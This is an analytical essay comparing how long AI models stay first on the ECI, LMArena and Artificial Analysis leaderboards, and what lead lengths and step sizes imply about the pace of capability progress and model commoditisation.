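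The Decoder's *ai benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that one model's score ranged from 74% to 80% depending on ordinary configuration settings. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, that difference corresponds to 1.7 index points, almost as much as the typical step between recent leaders. The difference between 92% and 98% would correspond to about seven points, although Epoch's fit would give such a result less weight.

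As benchmarks saturate, tuning a model for one of the remaining ones raises its index score more. Suppose a developer raises a model's score on one test from 50% to 73% without improving it in any other way. With a slope of 0.2, the model looks five points more capable on that test. If ten equally informative tests determine its index score, the score rises by about half a point. If only four tests are still informative, it rises by 1.25 points, more than GPT-5.3 Codex needed to take first place from GPT-5.2 Pro.

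## Whether other rankings show the same pattern

The seven-week median comes from one index, the ECI, which has its own choice of benchmarks and counting rules. LMArena ranks models by users' preferences, and Artificial Analysis uses a plain weighted average of test scores. Leads on both are also short, but the model in first place often differs from the ECI's.

### How votes become ratings

LMArena began as Chatbot Arena, a project at the University of California, Berkeley, and now calls itself Arena. As the programmer Simon Willison describes it, users send a prompt to two randomly selected anonymous models and pick the answer they prefer. The site then fits a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their matches. Each model gets one rating *R*, and the ratings predict how often users will prefer model A to model B:

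$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Suppose users prefer X to Y in 64 of 100 votes, and Y to Z in 64 of 100. By the formula, X is 100 points above Y and Y is 100 points above Z, so X should beat Z in 76% of votes, even if users have never compared the two. If users have compared them and X won only 70% of the votes, no set of ratings reproduces all three results. The fitted ratings are then the ones that make the actual votes most probable.

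This is the same S-curve as in the ECI, with opponents in place of benchmarks. New models meet opponents of about their own strength, so the Arena can't run out of hard tests the way a benchmark index can. The Arena's weakness is that voters may miss an error in a well-written answer.

Small rating gaps also take many votes to establish. A ten-point gap means that users prefer the better model 51.4% of the time. After 1,000 votes against equally good opponents, a model's rating has a standard error of about 11 points. Two models need roughly 10,000 votes each before a ten-point gap between them clearly exceeds the noise.

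### How long models stay first on the Arena

LMArena has analysed the models that have ranked first on its leaderboard since mid-2023. According to Smith's summary for the website AIgazine, they stayed first for about 35 days on average. Most former leaders dropped out of the top five within five months and out of the top ten in about seven. At the time of the analysis, o1 ranked 56th and Claude 3 Opus 139th.

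The comparable mean on the ECI is 52 days for the leads after GPT-4's, or 71 days with GPT-4's included. The Arena's leads are shorter by a third or by half, depending on whether the 35 days include GPT-4, which is unclear from Smith's summary. One likely reason is that the Arena often lists several settings of a model separately, such as Claude Opus 4.8 with and without extended thinking, which creates more chances for first place to change hands. Epoch uses only a model's best results.

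In late March 2024, Claude 3 Opus became the first model to displace the GPT-4 family from first place on the Arena. It also ended GPT-4's lead on the ECI, which dates the change to 29 February. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 4 March, and it took about three weeks to collect enough user votes to reach first place on the Arena. By then, Arena voters had already put GPT-4 Turbo ahead of the original GPT-4, while the ECI scores the two as practically equal.

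The wait for votes can distort short leads. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Claude Fable 5 joined the main text ranking one day after its release in June 2026, but GPT-5.6 Sol joined it on 31 July, 22 days after its release. A model that enters three weeks late can lose more than half of an average lead, or miss first place if a better model arrives first.

### The dispute over private testing

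In April 2025 a group of researchers accused the Arena of favouring a few large companies. Their main complaint was that a company could enter many unreleased variants of a model and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private variants that Meta had tested before releasing Llama 4. They also showed the advantage in a simulation where only one of two companies could test several variants, and in an experiment on the Arena itself.

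Even if all 27 variants were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would on average be about 20 points too high. Users would appear to prefer that variant to an equally good rival 53% of the time, and this error can be enough to put it first when the top models are close.

Willison also lists complaints that the Arena selected models from a few companies, most notably Google and OpenAI, for far more contests than others, and that it silently retired 205 of 243 public models. The retirements affected open-weight models most. Willison adds that the longer a model stays, the more chance it has to rise. In a Bradley–Terry fit, though, extra contests should mainly make a rating more precise, not higher.

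The Arena replied that it had designed its policy to prevent companies from simply reporting their highest test score. That answers only part of the complaint. If the Arena rates the released model on new votes, a lucky test score no longer counts, but the company can still release the variant that voters liked best. With 27 variants to choose from, it will probably find one that voters rate higher than its other abilities would suggest.

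The Arena has since refined its statistics, but the changes don't affect what companies can test in private. In May 2026 it began counting votes from the roughly 10% of ordinary one-model chats that it had turned into contests. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat, so the Arena added a term to the fit for each bias. It also planned to add votes from March to May retroactively, which would shift some scores slightly, much as a refit does on the ECI.

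### A weighted average that keeps changing

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is simpler: a model's score is a weighted sum of its test results, with a fixed weight for each test. In version 4.3, from September 2026, Artificial Analysis gives 30% of the weight to tasks that models carry out as agents, 30% to general abilities, 20% to coding and 20% to scientific reasoning. Tests with private questions or answers, which are harder to train for, make up 45% of the total weight.

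The weights make it possible to trace where a lead comes from. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) puts GPT-6 Astra six points above OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Multiplying the published differences by the weights accounts for about five of the six:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Weight | Index points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, rate of made-up answers | 92% | 51% | 5% | 2.1 |
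| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 40% | 59% | 10% | 1.9 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 60% | 69% | 5% | 0.5 |
| GDP.pdf | 27% | 31% | 10% | 0.4 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 4 points lower | 4 points higher | 10% | 0.4 |

(The first row assumes that the index uses the share of answers the model did not make up.) About a third of the gain therefore came from making up fewer answers. A ranking that did not test for made-up answers would have shown a smaller improvement.

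Artificial Analysis keeps replacing the tests in its Intelligence Index, partly because the best models saturate them. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes version 4.0, which added harder tests of business tasks in January 2026 and ranked GPT-5.2 first with 51 points. Version 4.1 followed in June. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, from version 4.2 because models had saturated it. Version 4.3 came out within days. By late autumn the index had reached version 5.0.1, and Artificial Analysis' methodology page listed nine tests. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka says the index's four categories count equally.

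Scores from different versions of an index are not comparable. Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 in June, 60 in July and 50 in version 4.3, although the model had not become worse. Claude Opus 5.5 took first place in late September with 58, almost seven points below Fable 5's first score, but it was the stronger model on the newer tests.

The order of the models is more stable than their scores. In July, Claude Opus 5 had 61 points, Fable 5 had 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 59. In version 4.3 they had 51, 50 and 47, so they kept their order while the gap between Opus 5 and Sol doubled. First place is less stable. Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra in version 4.2 and tied with it in version 4.3, without a new release from either company. One of the changes in version 4.3 was a harder edition of Terminal-Bench, on which Astra beat Fable 5.1 by seven percentage points, a difference worth 0.7 points on the index.

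### The leaders of 2026 on that index

Artificial Analysis publishes an article on most major releases, which makes it possible to reconstruct the leaders from late April onwards, but the record before then has gaps. In February, The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had taken first place. By April, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were tied, until GPT-5.5 took a three-point lead, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

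| Leader | Company | First from | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 23 April | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 28 May | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June | 45 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 24 July | 39 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (later tied with GPT-6 Astra) | Anthropic | 1 September | 21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 22 September | end date unknown |

(The durations are calculated from release dates, and each score comes from the version in use at the time.)

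The five completed leads have a median of 35 days and a mean of 30. Five leads in one busy summer are too few to show a typical length, and they include no counterpart to GPT-4's lead. Their lengths also depend heavily on one close result. Opus 5 beat Fable 5 by one point, and Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) describes the two as "effectively tied". If that one-point difference is not counted as a change of leader, Fable 5 led for 84 days, the same as on the ECI up to the release of Fable 5.1.

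Counting by company gives a very different result. Anthropic was first, alone or jointly, for about four months, from 28 May until at least late September. On 17 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second, still behind another company's model.

### When a second model answers for the leader

Fable 5 ranked first in June, but an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handled some of the index's tasks. Anthropic had given Fable 5 safeguards for sensitive subjects such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When they flag a request, the system can pass it to Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this happened on about 8% of the index's tasks, mostly science questions. Anthropic had put the rate at under 5% of sessions. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the share of tasks passed to Opus 4.8 ranged from 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions,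 to 2% on the office tasks of GDPval-AA.

Artificial Analysis credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers on the tasks passed on to that model. As a rough illustration, if those tasks carried 8% of the weight and Opus 4.8 got 60% of them right, they contributed 4.8 points to Fable 5's score. Counting them as failures would have cut the score from 64.9 to about 60, level with GPT-5.5 and possibly below Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 had answered them all and got 70% right, its score would have risen by 0.8 points.

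The combined score is fair to customers, who receive the combined system, but it measures less precisely what Anthropic's newest model can do alone. Entries after Fable 5, including Fable 5.1, have the same problem because they also use a fallback model.

Fable 5 was also unavailable for a while. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted on 16 June that nobody could use it, but kept it in first place. The Arena later discarded Fable 5's votes from before 1 July in four of its specialised rankings.

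### How close the top models are

Leads should end sooner when rivals are close behind. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that Fable 5's margin fell from four points to one between early June and mid-July. By then, the top three models came from three different companies and were within three points of one another. Six companies had models above 50 points, up from two in early June.

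In version 4.3, Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place with 53 points, and the best model from any other company, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, scored 48. The gap between the first and third companies had grown from three points to five, although the new tests may have spread scores further apart.

Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 covers an earlier period. It put the gap between first and tenth place on the Arena at 5.4% in early 2025, down from 11.9% a year before. As on the ECI, percentages of these ratings have no fixed meaning, so it is better to convert them into votes. At ratings of around 1,300, the gap shrank from about 155 points to 70. Users would have preferred the top model to the tenth about 71% of the time in early 2024, and still about 60% of the time a year later.

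### Different leaders on the same date

All three rankings therefore have leads of weeks rather than months in recent years, and both the ECI and the Arena have the GPT-4 family in front until Claude 3 Opus. They agree less often on who is first:

| Date | ECI | Arena (text) | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5, then GPT-5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | not compared |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | not compared |
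| Late April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | not compared | GPT-5.5 |
| Mid-June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro or Claude Fable 5 | not compared | Claude Fable 5 |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | not compared | Claude Opus 5 |

(The ECI has two possible leaders in June because its July and September editions disagree.)

The widest disagreement came in October 2025, when LMArena ranked Claude Opus 4.1 first. On the ECI, it was about six points behind GPT-5 Pro, and at least ten other models outscored it. Noise is unlikely to explain a difference that large. More plausibly, users reward qualities such as tone and clarity, which most benchmarks don't measure.

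A preference for Anthropic's style may also explain the result from March 2026. Arena's *March 2026* (2026) ranks versions of Claude Opus 4.6 at the top, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro third and GPT-5.4 sixth. On the ECI, GPT-5.4 was 0.7 points above Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.4 Pro was further ahead. The 0.7-point gap is well within the margin of error, so the two rankings hardly contradict each other here.

The two benchmark indices agree more closely with each other. When Artificial Analysis reported its three-way tie in April 2026, the best standard models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were within 1.3 points of one another on the ECI. GPT-5.5 then moved ahead on both indices, by about two points on the ECI and three on the Artificial Analysis index.

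OpenAI's Pro versions explain part of the remaining disagreement. Epoch AI ranks them as separate models, while the leading OpenAI entries on the Artificial Analysis index in 2026 were standard versions. Without the Pro versions, Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 by 2.4 points in the ECI's July edition, and it takes first place on 9 June in both editions of the ECI, as it did on the Artificial Analysis index.

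## What the length of a lead says about the pace of progress

All three rankings show leads of weeks in recent years, and it is tempting to take such short leads as a sign of fast progress. The two are related, but only through the size of the steps. Over any run of completed leads,

$$\text{pace} = \frac{\text{average step}}{\text{average lead}}$$

This is true by arithmetic. The highest score rises by the sum of the steps during the sum of the leads, and dividing both sums by the number of handovers turns them into averages. Between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-5.5 Pro, the highest score rose by 34.4 points in 15 steps over 784 days. That is an average of 2.3 points every 52 days, or 16 points a year. (Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year comes from a fitted line that starts with o1-mini, so it leaves out the large step up to that model.)

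If companies had released twice as many leaders, each with half the step, the average lead would have been 26 days and the pace would still have been 16 points a year. Something similar happened in practice. The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro splits the 784 days almost in half:

| Period | Completed leads | Average lead | Average step | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 February 2024 to 25 March 2025 | 6 | 65 days | 3.0 points | 16.9 |
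| 25 March 2025 to 23 April 2026 | 9 | 44 days | 1.8 points | 15.2 |

Leads became a third shorter, while the pace of progress fell slightly. Someone who looked only at the leads and assumed that steps stayed the same size would have concluded that progress had sped up by about 50%.

### Why a single lead is a poor guide

The pace we calculate from a single lead depends on whether we count the increase in the highest score that began the lead or the one that ended it. GPT-4 raised the highest score by a large amount, and Claude 3 Opus, which ended GPT-4's lead, raised it by only one more point. If we count only the second increase, progress seems to have almost stopped during GPT-4's lead.

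The public index doesn't show how large that step was, but Epoch AI extended the fit to older models for a study of long-term trends. The extended fit gave GPT-3.5 a score of 118.6, GPT-4 125.8 and Claude 3 Opus 126.6. By this measure, the highest score rose eight points from just before GPT-4's release to when Claude 3 Opus ended its lead, and seven of those points came from GPT-4. The seven points are a rough estimate because GPT-3.5's interval runs from 104 to 122.

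The same choice changes the result for other leaders:

| Leader | Lead | Pace from the step that began the lead | Pace from the step that ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 352 days | 7 points a year | 1 point a year |
| o1 | 98 days | 23 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 61 days | 12 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23 days | 47 | 20 |

The last three models all led during the two years in which the highest score rose by about 16 points a year, yet the rates calculated from their individual leads range from 3 to 47 points a year. A long lead can follow a large jump in the highest score, or it can occur while progress stalls. Over many leads, it hardly matters whether the calculation uses the step that begins each lead or the one that ends it, because the step that ends one lead begins the next.

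In the extended data, GPT-3.5 may have the longest lead, at 364 days, twelve days longer than GPT-4's. Epoch AI dates GPT-3.5 to 15 March 2022, and no later model in the data outscores it until GPT-4. The figure is uncertain because OpenAI released several models under the name GPT-3.5, and the date may not be that of the version that was scored. GPT-3.5 also scores only four points higher than Google's PaLM, from April 2022. But if GPT-3.5 did lead for about a year, GPT-4's lead was less exceptional than it appears in the public index.

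### How many leaders chance would produce

The earlier calculation for ten equally capable models also gives a baseline for the whole list. If all 168 models in the leads study by Epoch AI had been equally capable and had come out in random order, the expected number of leaders would have been

$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{168} \approx 5.7$$

with a standard deviation of about two. The published scores give 17 leaders from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro, far more than luck would explain.

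Without progress, leads would also keep getting longer. The leader after *n* releases would have an *n*/*m* chance of still being first after *m* releases. A model that was first among 168 would therefore have an even chance of staying first through the next 168 releases, and the first 168 took about three and a half years. Leads on the ECI still last weeks, which is good evidence that models are improving but little evidence of how fast.

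With steady improvement, leads eventually stop getting longer. In 1985 the mathematicians Rocco Ballerini and Sidney Resnick showed that when a series scatters randomly around a rising trend, the chance of a new record settles at a fixed level above zero, so new leaders keep arriving at a steady rate. Jasper Franke, Gregor Wergen and Joachim Krug later worked out how this rate depends on the trend and the scatter.

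The formula is simple if the scatter follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer upper tail. If each release is on average *d* points better than the one before, and *s* measures the scatter in points, the long-run chance that a release takes first place is

$$P(\text{new leader}) = 1 - e^{-d/s}$$

The highest score rose by 35.5 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro, or about 0.21 points per release. About one release in ten took first place, which fits a scatter of about two points. With these values, we can change one thing at a time:

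| Change | Chance that a release takes first place | Effect on the average lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | none |
| Pace doubles | 19% | 47% shorter |
| Scatter halves | 19% | 47% shorter |
| Number of releases doubles, same pace | 5% | 3% shorter |

In this model, the average lead is roughly the scatter among companies' models divided by the pace of progress. Leads can get shorter because progress speeds up or because companies' models become more alike, and it is impossible to tell which from the length of the leads alone. Extra releases hardly affect the average lead, since most of them fall short of the leader. They affect it much more if a company splits one large improvement into several small ones, because each release is then almost certain to beat the last.

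The model also gives a rough idea of how unusual GPT-4's 352-day lead was. With an average lead of 52 days, only about one lead in 800 would last that long. If the pace were half as fast and the average lead twice as long, about one in 30 would. Slow progress therefore makes GPT-4's long lead easier to explain, but GPT-4 probably also needed an unusually large head start.

Real leads vary less than this model predicts, probably because companies spread out their releases. The 15 completed leads after GPT-4's have a standard deviation of 24 days, compared with about 52 in the model. Even so, 15 leads are too few to detect anything but a large change. Comparing the average of eight leads with the average of the next eight takes more than two years of data, and the difference clearly exceeds chance only if it reaches about 25 days, nearly half the current average. The fall from 65 to 44 days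 in the table above is only 21 days.

### Long leads among supercomputers

The TOP500 list has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993, using one standard calculation. It also gives the combined speed of all 500 machines, a measure of progress that doesn't depend on the leader alone.

Japan's Earth Simulator took first place in June 2002 and kept it until November 2004. It was about five times as fast as the previous leader. While it led, the combined speed of the machines on the list also grew about fivefold, from roughly 220 to 1,130 trillion operations a second. The Earth Simulator stayed first because it had started so far ahead, even though the field was nearly doubling its speed every year.

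China's Tianhe-2 led for even longer, from June 2013 to June 2016, although it was only about twice as fast as the previous leader. Its lead came during a slowdown, when the combined speed grew 36% a year, from roughly 220 to 570 quadrillion operations a second.

So two leads of similar length coincided with very different rates of progress. To distinguish such cases, we need to know how large the leader's step was and how fast the rest of the field was improving. GPT-4's lead on the ECI seems to combine a large step at the start with slower progress while it lasted.

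### The acceleration in 2024

The main evidence for that slower progress is the fitted lines. Epoch AI started with 149 models released from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that had the highest score when they came out. It then fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, trying 5,000 dates for the breakpoint and choosing the one that gave the smallest squared errors.

The best date for splitting the trend into two lines was 8 April 2024. The highest score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI also compared them using two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. Two lines did better on both. In 2,000 random resamples of the 17 leaders, they did better 90% of the time on one criterion and about 80% of the time on the other.

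The size and date of the change are much less certain than its existence. The 90% range for the ratio of the two slopes is 1.3 to 3.1, and the range for the breakpoint is 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024. The breakpoint range begins three days after GPT-4's release and includes the rest of its lead.

The slope before the breakpoint, 8.3 points a year, also depends on a few old models with sparse data. It averages a sudden jump and a much slower rise. The highest score went from 104.0 for DeepMind's Gopher in December 2021 to 118.6 for GPT-3.5 three months later. Over the next 25 months, up to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, it rose by only 8.6 points, or about 4 a year.

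One score near the breakpoint also looks misdated. The data put Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.3 points in May 2024, but in the September 2026 scores only its September 2024 version is that high, and the May version is about five points lower. Correcting the date would probably move the breakpoint later.

Epoch AI reports that leaving out models from before 2023 doesn't substantially change its conclusions. In its later analysis, which leaves them out, it finds a rise of 6 points a year for models without reasoning training and 14 for models with it.

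The estimated acceleration partly reflects GPT-4's long lead. GPT-4 lost first place 39 days before the estimated breakpoint, and the top score was nearly flat during the year it led, which is one reason the trend line before the breakpoint is so shallow. Citing both the long lead and the slow earlier trend as evidence that progress has sped up therefore counts the same slow period in 2023 twice.

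Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for better evidence by adding three measures to the ECI: METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and an index based on WeirdML. It fitted eight types of curve to the early data and checked how well each predicted later results. On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, two separate lines described the data best, one for models without reasoning training and one for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

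The WeirdML index showed no acceleration. It has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could easily go undetected. WeirdML also gives models just five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers haven't focused on in training. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI therefore warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other areas.

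Short leads can distort a trend line fitted to one point per leader, because periods with many leaders get more weight and frequent releases can look like faster progress. To avoid this, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with daily values that rise smoothly from one leader to the next, and reached the same main conclusions.

### Leads on METR's measure

METR's time horizon is the length of the tasks, measured by how long they take skilled people, that a model completes half the time. METR uses its own tasks, so its measurement errors should be largely separate from the ECI's. Epoch AI dates an acceleration of 40% in this series to October 2024. The data it used also make it possible to list the leaders:

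| Leader | Released | Time horizon | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 5 minutes | 237 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (first version) | 6 November 2023 | 9 minutes | 227 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 19 minutes | 84 |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 22 minutes | 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 22 October 2024 | 30 minutes | 56 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 39 minutes | 69 |
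| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 56 minutes | 51 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 91 minutes | 84 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 110 minutes | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 114 minutes | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 137 minutes | 104 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 162 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 289 minutes | end of the data |

(METR has since revised its tasks and these values. The data cover only 33 models, so a missing model may have ended some leads earlier.)

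The typical lead on this measure is about as long as on the ECI, with a median of 56 days for completed leads after GPT-4's. But GPT-4 is no longer an outlier, because GPT-4 Turbo led for almost as long. The two long leads form a slow period, followed by a faster one with short leads. The margins of error are wide here too, with GPT-4's interval running from 2 to 10 minutes and GPT-4 Turbo's from 4 to 16. Because these overlap, GPT-4 Turbo may not have overtaken GPT-4, and the two leads may have been a single lead of 464 days.

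The identity between pace, steps and leads holds here if we count doublings of the time horizon instead of points. The time horizon doubled about every 8.5 months during the two long leads, and about every 4.3 months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5. The average lead fell from 232 days to 52, a factor of about 4.4. The faster pace accounts for a factor of about two, and smaller steps account for the rest.

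The split between faster progress and smaller steps depends on the end point. If the calculation stops at GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released five days before Claude Opus 4.5, the later doubling time lengthens to 5.5 months and smaller steps account for more of the change in leads. With either end point, leads shortened much more than progress sped up.

### The pace in 2026

Recent ECI scores are just as sensitive to the end date. The following figures all start with GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025 with a score of 150:

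| End point | Highest score | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2026, release of GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 16.5 |
| 9 June 2026, release of Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 14.9 |
| 31 August 2026, before the September releases | 162.5 | 11.7 |
| 3 September 2026, first release of GPT-6 Astra | 167 | 15.8 |
| About 10 November 2026, after the release of Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 19.1 |

The calculated pace of progress falls every day that the same model leads, then jumps when a new model takes the lead. Fable 5's long summer lead brought it down to about 12 points a year, but ten weeks later it was 19.

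The last row is the least certain, because Globaia doesn't name the model with 174 points. Claude Fable 5.2 is a plausible candidate. *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* (Hindustan Times) reports that it beat GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on several benchmarks. According to *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (PYMNTS), it also overtook Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index. If the 174 points belong to Gemini 4 Carbon or another earlier model, the highest score reached 174 sooner and the pace was above 19.

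A refit could have the opposite effect. Taking two points off the 174 to allow for one gives a pace of 17.5.

A score of 174 on 12 November 2026 would leave open whether progress has accelerated again. Epoch AI's September analysis extended the trend since o1-mini, with a band that should contain the next leader's score 90% of the time. For that date, the trend line is at 168.0 and the band runs from 164.5 to 174.05, so a score of 174 would be about five months ahead of the line but still just inside the band. That fits Epoch AI's comment in October that the upward trend was continuing unabated.

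Claude Mythos Preview shows how easily one new model can make progress appear to speed up. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's analysis in the model's documentation, compares the rate of progress before and after three possible breakpoints. With a break at Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.5, the rate roughly doubled, to nearly 30 points a year. With a break at Claude Opus 4.6, it more than quadrupled, to 67 points a year. Opus 4.6 came out only about two months before Mythos Preview, so the highest estimate is based on very little data. Mythos Preview's score also has a wide margin of error, because few benchmarks are hard enough for it.

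### What could have shortened the leads

Faster progress is only one possible reason for shorter leads, and the others leave different traces in the data:

| Explanation | Leads | Steps | Confidence intervals | Share of handovers between companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster progress | shorter | same size or larger | no change | no change |
| More competitors near the top | shorter | smaller | no change | higher |
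| More frequent releases by the leading company | shorter | smaller | no change | lower |
| Benchmark saturation | usually shorter on an index | no clear change | wider, mainly upwards | no clear change |

We can compare these predictions with the 13 months before and the 13 months after the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average lead fell from 65 days to 44, and the average step fell from 3.0 points to 1.8. Rivals ended four of the six leads in the earlier period but only three of the nine in the later one. OpenAI ended the other six by overtaking its own models.

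This pattern best fits the leading company releasing models more often. Faster progress would have raised the pace, but the pace fell slightly. With more competitors near the top, the lead should have passed between companies more often, but it did so less often. The numbers are small, though. Competition may also have shortened the leads by pushing OpenAI to release models more often, which a count of who overtook whom wouldn't show.

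The intervals are weak evidence about the pace of progress, because the upper margins that suggested saturation in July had shrunk sharply by September. Some of the short leads may also be due to noise.

GPT-4's lead was 6.7 times as long as the average later one. If progress sped up by a factor of 1.85, as Epoch AI's two lines suggest, smaller steps must account for the remaining factor of about 3.6. That would make GPT-4's step about eight points, close to the seven-point gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the extended data. Faster progress therefore explains part of why leads got shorter after GPT-4, but smaller steps probably explain more.

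### "Faster but smaller"

The Decoder's phrase for the recent jumps is accurate as a comparison with GPT-4 and the first reasoning models, but less accurate as a description of a trend. The fall in the average step comes entirely from o1-mini and o1, and the median step rose slightly between the two 13-month periods, from 1.7 points to 2.0. A better summary is that a few large jumps interrupt a long series of small ones. GPT-6 Astra, about 4.5 points above Fable 5, may be another large jump, although the two scores come from different editions.

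The phrase also combines more frequent jumps, which raise the pace of progress, with smaller jumps, which lower it. After March 2025 the two effects nearly cancelled out.

### Does a shrinking edge make models a commodity?

A different argument is based on the size of the lead. In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, the economist Brad DeLong quotes a calculation by the investor Paul Kedrosky that the best model's edge over the 90th-percentile model has fallen from 26% in the index's early years to 6% now. Kedrosky concludes that models are becoming a commodity, a product that customers choose mainly by price. DeLong adds that if AI were a winner-take-all market, OpenAI's lead in 2023 should have let it pull further ahead, but it didn't. If models are interchangeable, he argues, profits will go to firms that can combine them with their own data and procedures.

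The percentages are a poor basis for this argument because the ECI's zero is arbitrary. Moving it by 100 points could cut a 6% edge to less than 4%. A small percentage can also correspond to a large difference in performance. A 6% edge at today's level is about nine points, and on a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, a model nine points better would score 86% where the other scores 50%.

The advantage has still shrunk when measured in points. On the September scores, GPT-4 was about 8 points above the 90th percentile of models released in 2023, while Fable 5 was about 4 points above the 90th percentile of models released from January to August 2026. That is a drop of about half, much smaller than the fall from 26% to 6%.

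Even that comparison overstates how many companies have caught up. In 2026, the six models closest behind Fable 5 all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. The best model from any other company, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was 5.2 points behind Fable 5. GPT-4 led its best rival by almost the same margin in 2023, 5.1 points. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* cites the close ECI scores of July 2026 as support for the commodity argument, but the top three models came from two companies.

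Kedrosky also points out that the index has risen in a straight line rather than exponentially, and takes this as evidence against accelerating progress. But the shape of the trend depends on the scale. If five points still correspond to about a doubling of METR's time horizon, a steady 14 points a year means the time horizon doubles about every four months, which is exponential growth.

DeLong's point about 2023 is harder to dismiss, since Anthropic overtook GPT-4 and Google later took first place twice. But OpenAI was still first 78% of the time between February 2024 and April 2026, so its early advantage lasted, though it didn't grow without limit.

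Prices would be a more direct test of whether models are becoming a commodity, but the index doesn't include them. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 cost $2.03 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, while Fable 5 cost $2.75 and scored one point lower. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic also priced Fable 5.2 below Fable 5.1. Prices should fall if Kedrosky is right, but cheaper computation would also lower them. To separate the two causes, one would need to know whether the companies' profit margins are also shrinking.
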